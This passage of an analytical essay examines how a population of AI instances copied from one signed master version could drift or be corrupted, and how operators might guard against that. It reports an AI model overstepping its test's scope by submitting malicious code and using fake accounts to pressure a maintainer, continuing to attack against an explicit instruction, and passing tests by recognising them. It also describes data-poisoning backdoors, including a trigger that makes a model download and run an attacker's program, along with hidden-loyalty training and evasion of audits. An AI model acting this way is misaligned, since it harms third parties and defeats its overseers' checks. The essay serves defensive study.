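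Another approach is to find the examples that carry the trait and delete them. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a behaviour. For one model, the best method was good at finding the numbers that spread a preference for dogs, but worse at finding those that spread a preference for elephants. When it ranked whole examples instead of single tokens, it had almost no effect for some combinations of model and animal.

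A more reliable method was to look for tokens on which teachers with different preferences would disagree. An operator could similarly try marking the places where an instance's output differs from what the clean master would have written. But useful lessons also change what an instance writes, so this comparison would mark those changes too.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that earlier ways of finding or suppressing the signal require knowing which trait to look for. An operator worried about unexpected drift doesn't know which trait that is.

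It may be safer to discard the instance's own text. In the berthing case, a person could describe the idea in a few sentences, and a fresh instance of the master could then produce the training examples. Any hidden traits in those examples would be ones the master already had. Nobody seems to have tested this as a complete procedure, and it works only for lessons that somebody can describe. The fresh instance also shouldn't read the original output. Weckbecker and colleagues cite experiments in which a model picked up traits from such data in its prompt, without any training.

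### Repeated merging

A trait that survives one merge may survive many. Vo and colleagues trained a model to favor owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first one generated. They continued for ten generations, training each fresh copy on the previous one's numbers. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, its student in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The researchers followed three such chains and chose two of them because most of their data passed the filter, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

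When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still shifted in the direction associated with loving owls on every prompt. A behavioural test under the wrong conditions could therefore pass a candidate that still has the trait. The researchers found that direction by examining other models they had trained to love owls, which an operator looking for an unknown trait couldn't do.

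Traits could also grow stronger over repeated merges. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery, hostility to humans and superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. With ordinary training on examples, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In a version that used documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait, and amplification usually made the writing worse.

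Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, gave different results. In each round, the researchers treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. Traits reliably grew stronger when each round continued training the latest model, but mostly didn't when each round started again from the original.

An operator should probably build every candidate from the same original weights, using the full list of accepted lessons, instead of adding each lesson to the latest master. This requires more computing and careful storage of all the data, but it lets the operator remove a bad lesson by deleting it from the list and retraining. However, restarting doesn't remove traits carried by the data. The owl preference lasted ten generations even though every generation restarted from the original weights.

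### Averaging what many instances learned

Federated learning can merge lessons without anyone reading them. Many participants start with the same model, and each trains a copy on its own data. A central server collects the changes, averages them and sends out the result for another round. Companies use the method when participants want to keep their data private. An operator could average the changes from 1,000 harbour instances in the same way.

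The trouble is that one faulty participant can ruin an ordinary average. Suppose five sound instances want to change a weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and each faulty one sends 100. A trimmed average drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values first:

| Faulty instances | Ordinary average | Drop one at each end | Drop two at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
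| 2 | 29.3 | 20.8 | 1.1 |

The operator has to guess how many participants are faulty. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that guessing too low can make the result arbitrarily bad, as in the bottom row. Guessing too high costs accuracy. With *n* participants, *f* of them faulty, and protection against *g*, the best achievable limit on the squared error grows in proportion to

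*g* / (*n* − *f* − *g*)

If 5 of 100 instances are faulty, protecting against 40 faulty instances instead of 5 makes this quantity about 13 times as large. No method works if half or more of the instances are faulty.

Sound instances also disagree, because they do different work. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that when honest participants' data differ, the robust methods they studied leave some error that more training can't remove. For example, if 95 instances work in large ports and five in fishing villages, a robust average may discard the villages' lessons as faults, even though the master may need those lessons most. The average will also preserve any drift that most instances share.

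*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail when participants train language models through adapters. It proposes a classifier that detects malicious updates by their patterns, but the classifier doesn't transfer well to other models and may become less reliable as the shared model changes over a long training run.

For a germline design, averaging is a poor substitute for the vetted channel. It limits the influence of a few bad instances, but it never produces a lesson that a person could read and reject.

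### Successors that AI helps to build

An operator could close all these channels and still let instances influence the next master by having them help build it. Feng and colleagues note that language models now write training data, filter it, label which answers are better and judge other models' outputs. Models also write the software.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The 80% figure is probably too low, because the company can't trace all of Claude's code and the code not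 credited to Claude includes some that other software generated automatically.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude agents could work by themselves on the safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

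People still seem to have better judgment than AI models about what to do next. When a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64% of the time. But when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another instance of Claude judged the suggestions in both cases.

Code can affect a successor's goals even if it expresses no opinions. A drifted instance can change what the next master learns by editing the program that filters training data, or change which candidate passes by editing the tests. It could also do this unintentionally, for example by making an ordinary mistake in a filter.

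Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If people could still read only as much code as they merged in 2024, they would read about an eighth of the code being merged now. Claude therefore also reviews every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But when the writer and the reviewer are instances of the same master, they may miss the same mistakes, as copies do when they vote.

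Anthropic says AI is not yet designing its successor there without people. It warns that if this happens, today's rare cases of misalignment could compound from one model to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It also says well-aligned models might find better safety methods than people have.

An operator could require people to read every change to the few programs that select training data, score candidates and create instances, and let AI write most of the other code. It could also record which model produced each dataset, so it would know which successors to rebuild if a master turned out to be flawed.

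## Corruption of the master version

A fault in the master version affects every instance copied from it, whereas a fault in a single working instance usually lasts only until its next reset. Resetting the instances doesn't fix a faulty master, because a reset restores the same weights. Having the instances vote doesn't help either, because they all share those weights. A germline design therefore trades many small, independent failures for rare failures that every instance shares.

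### Ten bad lineages or one bad master

Suppose a million self-copying instances form 1,000 separate lineages of equal size, and each lineage has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. About ten lineages will become corrupt that year. Now suppose that all million instances come from one master, and that careful protection lowers its chance of corruption to 0.1% a year. In most years no instances will become corrupt, but each year there is a 0.1% chance that all of them will.

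| | 1,000 lineages | One master |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of corrupt instances | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that any instance is corrupt | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| Chance that more than half are corrupt | Effectively zero | 0.1% |

The lineages are worse if a single corrupt instance could cause a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. They are also worse if harm grows in proportion to the number of corrupt instances, since they produce ten times as many on average. The master is worse if corrupt instances do most of their harm by acting together. If ten corrupt lineages tried to take over a country's ports and power stations, 990 sound ones could resist, but a corrupt master would leave no sound instances to do so.

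For cases in between, suppose harm is proportional to the number of corrupt lineages raised to the power *a*, and count a corrupt master as 1,000 corrupt lineages. The expected harm is then about 10ᵃ for the lineages and 0.001 × 1,000ᵃ for the master. These are equal when *a* is 1.5. If *a* is 2, so that twice as many corrupt lineages do four times as much harm, the expected harm from the master is roughly ten times greater.

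This calculation understates the risk from separate lineages, because corrupt ones may copy themselves faster and spread. But it also ignores that they make recovery easier. An operator with ten corrupt lineages can compare them with the 990 sound ones and make replacements from those. After a bad master release, no running instance is sound, so the operator needs a reference from somewhere else.

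A master can become corrupt in four ways:

- Its makers sign it without noticing a flaw.
- An attacker tampers with its training.
- An attacker gets a malicious file through the process that builds and signs the master.
- The people who legitimately hold the signing keys misuse them.

### Flaws that nobody intended

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers running its software, and millions of those computers crashed, though no attacker was involved. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million machines and mentions disruption at hospitals and airlines.

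CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the format for the rules, which had 21 fields, and the program that applied them, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch dated from February. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and the first rules it released accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules did require that value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and the computer crashed. The tool that checked new rules before release had missed the problem because it was also designed for 21 values.

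CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The company classed it as configuration data rather than code and did not release it in stages. An operator could make the same mistake with a master version by testing new weights for months and then sending a new default prompt to every instance in an afternoon.

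Claude Mythos 5 is an example of an AI model with an unintended flaw. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

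*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project to mean that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, so the cause was probably in the weights and not in one instance's history. The other 34 runs stayed within the rules, which shows that a flaw can be present in every instance and still appear in only some.

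### Poisoned training data

An attacker can influence a master version without access to the developer's computers by posting text on the web that the developer later trains on. The aim is usually a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger training set did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. The number needed stayed nearly the same across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 260 billion tokens. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, put that number at around 250. If each had 1,000 tokens, the poisoned documents would make up about one millionth of the largest training set.

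Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor of this kind can survive the later training that turns a model into an agent. Their poison looked like ordinary technical writing. One document described a routine repair and mentioned that a file path containing the word "anthropic" called for a certain command, which downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it. The researchers mixed such documents into the web text for three models at a rate of 0.1% and kept all the later training data clean.

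| Model size (parameters) | Prompts with the trigger on which at least one of 32 attempts included the command |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

None of the models produced the command on a standard set of ordinary prompts. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, so capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker would have to get 100 million tokens into the training set, but the backdoor still worked occasionally with only 500,000. These models are tiny by current standards. The trend with size is worrying, but three sizes are too few to show whether it continues.

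A dishonest trainer can do more to corrupt a model than someone who only posts web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly makes the model approve any application with a valid digital signature hidden in its least important digits. Only the company has the signing key. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature, so no practical amount of testing the model's answers will reveal it.

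Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple types of model, even an inspector with the weights and all the training data could not efficiently detect a backdoor. The company in their construction uses the agreed data and training program, and tampers only with the random numbers from which training starts. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of result to more general networks. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and they show that a skilled trainer could plant such a backdoor, not that any existing model has one.

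Less sophisticated backdoors are also difficult to find. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors. They assumed an inspector who has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that searched for the trigger by optimising the prompt never found it. Testing about 24,000 candidate triggers one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the correct trigger among the candidates. An unknown five-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of that size would have about 8 × 10²¹ possibilities.

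If the inspector finds a backdoor, the safest response is probably to retrain the master without the poisoned data. According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), nobody yet knows how to remove learned backdoors effectively from a model already in use.

### A malicious update with a valid signature

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows how a signing process can approve a malicious file without anyone stealing a key. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to manage their networks. Intruders got into the machines on which the company built Orion and installed a tool there. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how it worked:

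1. The tool checked once a second whether a build of Orion had started.
2. When one had, it replaced a single source file with a version that contained a backdoor.
3. The build system compiled the altered file along with everything else.
4. When the build finished, the tool put the original file back.

Developers who looked at the source code before or after the build would have seen nothing unusual. The tool also checked that the original file was the expected version, because a mismatch could have broken the build and prompted an investigation.

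SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The signature was valid because the company had built the file itself. BTW Media reports that fewer than 18,000 customers may have obtained the affected releases. The intruders then broke into the systems of a much smaller number of those customers, including nine US federal agencies.

Dividing the signing key among five people would not have prevented this, since all five would have received the same file from the same build system and had no reason to refuse to sign it. Requiring several approvals helps against this kind of attack only if the approvers check different things. For example, one might rebuild the file on separate machines while another tests it.

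### Tests that a master can recognise

Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations that a million instances will encounter, and a backdoor stays hidden unless a test contains its trigger. Testing is also becoming harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

After the Mythos 5 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, all newer Claude models. But the newer models' reasoning mentioned a possible test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5's, which mentioned one in only 2% of runs, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used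 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

An operator that rejects every candidate that fails its tests may end up favouring candidates that recognise tests. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates are sound, and that 10 of the 50 unsound ones behave well only because they know they are being tested. If the tests catch the other 40, one in six of the candidates that pass will be unsound, and further tests of the same kind will not find them.

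Interviewing a candidate about its goals doesn't solve the problem either, because what a model says can differ from what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues had Mythos 5 continue the original attack from a summary, to which they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they questioned the model separately, it usually agreed, given enough of this evidence, that attacking would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 pieces of evidence in the summary. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

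### Rebuilding a master to check it

Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture from 1984, explained how to hide a backdoor that no inspection of the source code would reveal. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the instructions that a machine runs. It is itself a program, so programmers use an existing compiler to make the next one. The attack goes like this:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
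2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Make a binary of the altered compiler, then delete both changes from its source code.

All the source code is now clean, but every compiler descended from that binary has the backdoor and passes it on. An AI master that writes training data for its successor could pass on a hidden trait in much the same way, as the teacher model passed on its preference for owls through number sequences.

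*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a method for detecting Thompson's attack. Suppose a compiler, A, is said to have compiled itself from its own source code. You compile that source code with an unrelated compiler to get B. The bits of A and B will differ, because the two compilers translate differently, but A and B should behave identically. You then compile the same source code with B. The result will match A bit for bit if A has no backdoor, but not if A contains Thompson's, because that backdoor isn't in the source code. The unrelated compiler doesn't have to be perfect, so long as it doesn't contain a matching backdoor.

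For a trained model, the source consists of the training data, the training program and the starting random numbers. An operator could use Wheeler's method to check the compiler for the training program. A separate team could then repeat the training on its own machines and compare hashes of the weights. This would catch an attacker who swapped a file during one of the runs, as happened at SolarWinds. To prevent the trick with random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

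The check is expensive because it requires training the master twice. Both teams also have to prevent rounding differences, or the hashes will differ even if nobody has cheated. A match shows only that the weights came from the stated source. If the training data were poisoned, both teams would produce the same backdoor and their hashes would still match.

Wheeler's method carries over least well when an older model wrote some of the training data, which is the case most like Thompson's. Replacing that model with an unrelated one would change the data and therefore the weights, so the operator could compare only how the two resulting models behave. A backdoor would show up only if the comparison happened to include its trigger.

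### Spare masters, staged releases and old versions

An operator could also divide the population among several masters. If three masters each have an independent 0.1% chance of corruption, the chance that all three are corrupt falls to one in a billion, although the chance that at least one is corrupt rises to 0.3%. As with voting, shared causes limit the benefit. If 5% of each master's risk comes from something that would corrupt all three, such as poisoned web pages in all their training sets, the chance of losing the whole population is at least 1 in 20,000. Reducing that chance much further would require masters with different data, staff and build systems, as well as different weights.

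Staged release works well against quick, obvious failures. If CrowdStrike had sent its rules to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. It has since adopted staged releases, with a waiting period at each stage. But *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* reports that SolarWinds signed infected updates from March 2020, and MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* dates the discovery to mid-December. To catch this, a staged release would have had to hold the updates at an early stage for about nine months.

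An operator can compare each new master with old ones, which provide some of the missing reference. This comparison can't reveal a flaw that both versions share, and the test inputs will never include most triggers. The operator should still keep old masters, along with the data, programs and random numbers that produced them, because investigators without these materials are in the weak position that Hughes and colleagues describe. Instances of the current master shouldn't be able to alter any of this archive.

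### Who holds the keys

The people who can sign a new master control every instance copied from it. A would-be dictator normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse. If AI instances ran a country's police and army, the agreement of three key holders might be enough. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. This would be true of a germline design that works perfectly, and the better it resists every other kind of change, the more power its key holders have.

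There seems to be no public record of key holders at an AI company secretly making a model loyal to themselves. The closest evidence is an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, who trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, if this would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

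Auditors who didn't know which politician the models favoured detected nothing with any of five questioning techniques. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique worked 17% of the time. Another language model that read samples of the training data could pick out the poisoned examples, though less precisely when they were rarer. Key holders who wanted a master version loyal to themselves would presumably hide that data, so an outside group should receive its own copy before anyone signs the master version.

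Requiring more signatures makes both abuse and repairs harder. Suppose each key holder has an independent 5% chance of being willing to misuse the key and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders would misuse their keys | Chance that too few are in reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

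The figures for misuse are far too optimistic if all the key holders work for one company, because a single chief executive could pressure all of them. Dividing the keys among the developer, a government regulator and outside bodies that answer to neither would be better. Even then, a government with enough power over the other key holders could collect the signatures it needed.

Different decisions can require different numbers of signatures. Any two of the seven holders might be able to pause minting, while replacing the master would take five. A small group could then act quickly on a suspected fault but couldn't install its own master. Pausing would still give that group power over a hospital or an army that depends on new instances and may not be able to wait, so each pause should expire unless more holders confirm it. Machines could also reject any master that isn't in a public log,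 which would at least prevent the holders from replacing it secretly.

Key holders also retire and die. If the remaining holders choose the replacements, a small group could keep control of the population for generations. If an elected government chooses them, it could fill the seats with its own supporters and then sign a new master. Long, overlapping terms would slow such a takeover, as they do for judges, but would also delay the removal of a bad holder. Giving the keys to AI instances would avoid the need to replace holders who die, but instances of the current master should never hold enough keys to approve its successor, because a corrupt master could then sign the next one.

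## Local master versions and light-speed delays in space

Key holders can replace a bad master only on machines their messages reach, and no message travels faster than light. Within the solar system, machines could usually wait for a signal, which takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune. Friedman (1996) suggested in *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication* that people on Earth could keep the plans for all self-replicating machines in the solar system and broadcast them as needed.

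The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a settlement there would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth. A signal would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If a distant settlement had to ask Earth for every new instance, a reactor that lost its AI controller would fail long before the replacement arrived. Each settlement therefore needs its own copy of the master version and the authority to create instances from it.

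A galaxy with a billion settlements would then have a billion places where somebody can mint copies, and no central operator could inspect most of them in time to matter. Finnveden and colleagues note that a civilisation wanting only to outlive the Sun could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems, with delays of a few years. The problems below are much worse for a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy.

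### Staying the same or learning

Suppose two settlements 1,000 light-years apart start with identical masters. If both freeze their masters, they stay identical without any communication, but they also keep every mistake they started with. If each settlement improves its master once a year, each will have made 1,000 changes before it hears about the other's first one.

Engineers who run databases at several sites face the same choice. They call a system consistent if every site gives the same up-to-date answer, and available if every working site keeps responding and accepting changes. A system can't be both when the connection between its sites fails, a result known as the CAP theorem. Suppose site A accepts a change while it is cut off from site B, and somebody then asks B a question that the change affects. B can either answer from its old version, which makes the system inconsistent,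 or wait to hear from A, which makes it unavailable. B can't avoid this choice, because it can't detect whether A has changed anything.

On Earth a broken connection usually lasts minutes or hours, but sites around different stars always lack recent information about each other because signals take years to arrive. To keep their master versions in agreement, two settlements 1,000 light-years apart would both have to approve each change before either used it, and a proposal and reply would take at least 2,000 years. If one settlement died out, the other could never change its master version again.

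If both settlements only add measured facts to a list, such as the positions of comets, they can combine their lists in any order and get the same result. Rulings about the goal are harder to combine. In the election with 11 million copies of one citizen, one settlement might rule that every copy can vote and the other that none can. By the time each hears of the other's decision, it will have built 1,000 years of law on its own ruling.

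Finnveden and colleagues expect separated settlements to develop different procedures, but think this is compatible with lock-in. Each settlement would carry exactly the same values and rules for resolving differences when they meet. One such rule might be that the earlier ruling wins. That rule would need to specify whose clock is used, because under relativity, observers can disagree about the order of two rulings made 1,000 light-years apart and less than 1,000 years apart.

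Exact copying ensures that both settlements have the same rule. The losing side might not obey it, since obeying might mean taking the vote away from millions of citizens. Frozen masters make obedience more likely because the minds that must accept the result are the same ones that agreed to the rule. A settlement could also freeze only the master that interprets the goal and let its tools and factual records change. This is probably the best compromise, but new facts can still change the frozen master's decisions.

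### Revoking a key across light-years

The delay before a revocation arrives depends on where the theft happens. Suppose a thief on Earth steals a signing key and broadcasts a false master, and the key holders discover the theft 50 years later and broadcast a revocation. Both signals travel at the speed of light, so every settlement receives the revocation 50 years after the false master, however far away it is.

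A theft at a settlement 3,000 light-years away is much worse. The thief can use the false master there at once and send it to neighbouring stars. News of the theft takes 3,000 years to reach Earth, and the revocation takes another 3,000 to arrive. For those 6,000 years, the local machines would accept the false master as genuine. The ledger that blocks a revoked agent's descendants would not help, because the local copy would be just as out of date.

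Neighbours could react faster if they could revoke keys themselves. A warning from a settlement ten light-years away could arrive ten years after that settlement learned of the theft. But then any settlement could shut down minting at another by accusing it falsely. The temporary pause, which expires unless more key holders confirm it, works badly here because Earth's confirmation would take thousands of years to arrive.

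A false master could also leave by ship. The table shows how far a ship travels before a revocation sent 50 years after its departure reaches it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) considers the three higher speeds for probes with different kinds of engine.

| Ship's speed (share of light speed) | Distance before the message catches up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 light-years |
| 50% | 50 light-years |
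| 80% | 200 light-years |
| 99% | 4,950 light-years |

The slowest ship would still be between stars when the message arrived. The fastest could have founded a settlement almost 5,000 light-years away, where the false master would control the receiver and could ignore the message. Each settlement would therefore need a separate device that can receive revocations and stop minting, and that the master can't alter.

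Using force to carry out a revocation would be harder still. In a 1998 email about settlers who slip ahead of everyone else, Hanson estimated that the cost of catching them grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai agreed that the enforcers would have to be other settlers in the same area. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* concludes that kill switches that deny replicators centrally supplied resources would not apply to an interstellar probe.

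Earth could instead send a yearly notice that the current key is still good. A settlement 3,000 light-years away would learn each year that the key had been good 3,000 years earlier. If the notices stopped, it would have to either halt all minting, which might kill the settlement, or carry on without supervision. Renewing keys has a similar problem. Earth could announce a stronger signature algorithm as soon as the old one looked weak, but somebody near the settlement might break the old one before the announcement arrived.

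### Copying errors

The oldest objection to self-replicating probes is that they might mutate. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that this risk would stop a cautious civilisation from ever building them, according to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) compares the danger to cancer, since a mutated probe might lose the goals of a healthy one and fill the galaxy with copies of itself.

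Wiley answers that settling the galaxy takes only about 100 billion copying events, one per star, whereas a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. Wiley therefore estimates that the risk of a "cancer" among the probes would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk, even if engineers did no better than evolution. The comparison is rough because nobody knows whether copying a probe would be as reliable as dividing a cell. Wiley's much stronger point is that designers could build in a check, perhaps a simple checksum, that stops any altered copy from starting up.

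The hash of the master version could serve as this check. A 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a randomly damaged file has roughly a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the right one by accident. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars in the visible universe at about 5 × 10²². Suppose that every one of them has a settlement that copies its master once a second for a trillion years, and that every single copy comes out damaged:

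1. A trillion years is about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ seconds, so the settlements make about 1.6 × 10⁴² copies.
2. Each damaged copy has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸, of passing the check.
3. The expected number that pass is therefore about 1.4 × 10⁻³⁵.

In practice, copying would damage only a tiny share of the files. When a copy fails the check, the settlement makes another or repairs the file from its error-correcting storage.

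The check has to compare each copy with the original's hash. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) mentions probes that would tolerate small mutations when recognising their own kind. If each probe compared its offspring only with itself, 100 tolerated mutations in a row could add up to an unacceptable change.

The calculation convincingly addresses the original fear that accidental mutations would slip through because there are so many copies, but it applies only to random damage. Someone who broke the hash function could construct a false master that passed the check, and a bug in the checking program could let damaged files through at every settlement that used it.

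Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would also keep the chain of copies short. One solar system would launch probes directly at all the galaxies within reach, and each probe would build more after it arrived. They estimate that the launches would use about six hours of the Sun's energy output. If the first probe in a galaxy launched others directly at each star, a master there would be two interstellar journeys from the original, whereas crossing the Milky Way in hops of five light-years would take 20,000 journeys.

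### Errors in building machines

A probe that makes its own tools can pass on defects even with a perfect file, as Phoenix's faulty robot arm would. Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that these defects could get worse with each generation and stop self-replicating probes "without a single bit being changed" in their computers.

Kowald takes the idea from biology. Ribosomes build proteins, including the proteins that make up the next ribosomes, so errors in one generation of ribosomes can cause more errors in the next. In biologists' models of this process, the error rate settles at a stable level if the ribosomes are accurate enough. Otherwise, each generation makes more errors than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which is called an error catastrophe.

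Error can level off or keep growing over generations of tools, depending on how much each generation inherits. If each generation adds a 1% error of its own and inherits half of its parents' error, the total settles at 2%. If each generation still adds 1% but inherits its parents' error made 10% larger, the total passes 100% in the 26th generation.

In Kowald's own model, each generation works 95% as well as the one before. After *n* generations, a probe works at 0.95ⁿ of the original level, and the time it needs to copy itself, in years, is

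425 / (0.95ⁿ − 0.1)

The first copy takes 500 years. Later copies take longer, and copying stops at about the 45th generation, when function falls to 10%. With stars five light-years apart and probes moving at 1% of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The probes never get past 225 light-years.

The model assumes the decay rather than deriving it, since any copying accuracy below 100% eventually stops the probes. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid an error catastrophe, as living cells do, but argues that they would have no reason to. People who live for a few thousand years at most would care mainly about nearby stars, and would accept lower accuracy because probes with fewer quality checks copy themselves faster. An AI institution planning for a trillion years would have the motive that Kowald's engineers lack. So for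 a germline design, this objection depends more on what the builders choose than on what is possible.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, proposes precision measurement and calibration to keep manufacturing accurate over many generations. A new robot arm should be measured against something that is the same everywhere, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, because a ruler made by the old arm might have the old arm's error. Faulty chips could also run a perfect master incorrectly, so the master should travel with test inputs and their correct outputs. A settlement can then check new computers before minting copies on them.

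Ellery also proposes a cap on the number of generations, modelled on the limit on how many times normal human cells can divide. This resembles the depth limit on AI helpers that start their own helpers. With only two generations of probes, even Kowald's 95% figure would leave the last ones working at 90%. But the replicator in Armstrong and Sandberg's main design weighs 30 grams and would have to build several generations of larger machinery before it could launch anything. Errors could also build up over those generations.

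### Selection without copying errors

Competition could change which goals fill the galaxy even with perfect copying, as Karnofsky feared. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models settlers who land at a star, use its resources to grow, and launch "seeds" at other stars. In the model, each star belongs to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes that settlers' values differ or can change, that settlements are free to act on those values, and that the process runs for a very long time. Under these assumptions, the settlers who maintain the highest average speed end up holding the frontier.

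Settlers at a stable frontier would have almost nothing to spare. If two seeds from each star survived on average, some settlers could launch fewer seeds a little sooner and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until, on average, only one seed from each star survived.

If one master version expands at 50% of the speed of light and another at 49% because it spends some time on other projects, then after 100,000 years the first will be 1,000 light-years ahead and will have claimed the stars in between.

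Hanson doesn't attribute the differences in values to copying errors, and wrote in another 1998 email that it wasn't clear how much mutation there would be. If every settlement descends from one frozen master, there is little variation for selection to act on. The objection applies fully if several founders send out different masters, or if settlements let their masters learn.

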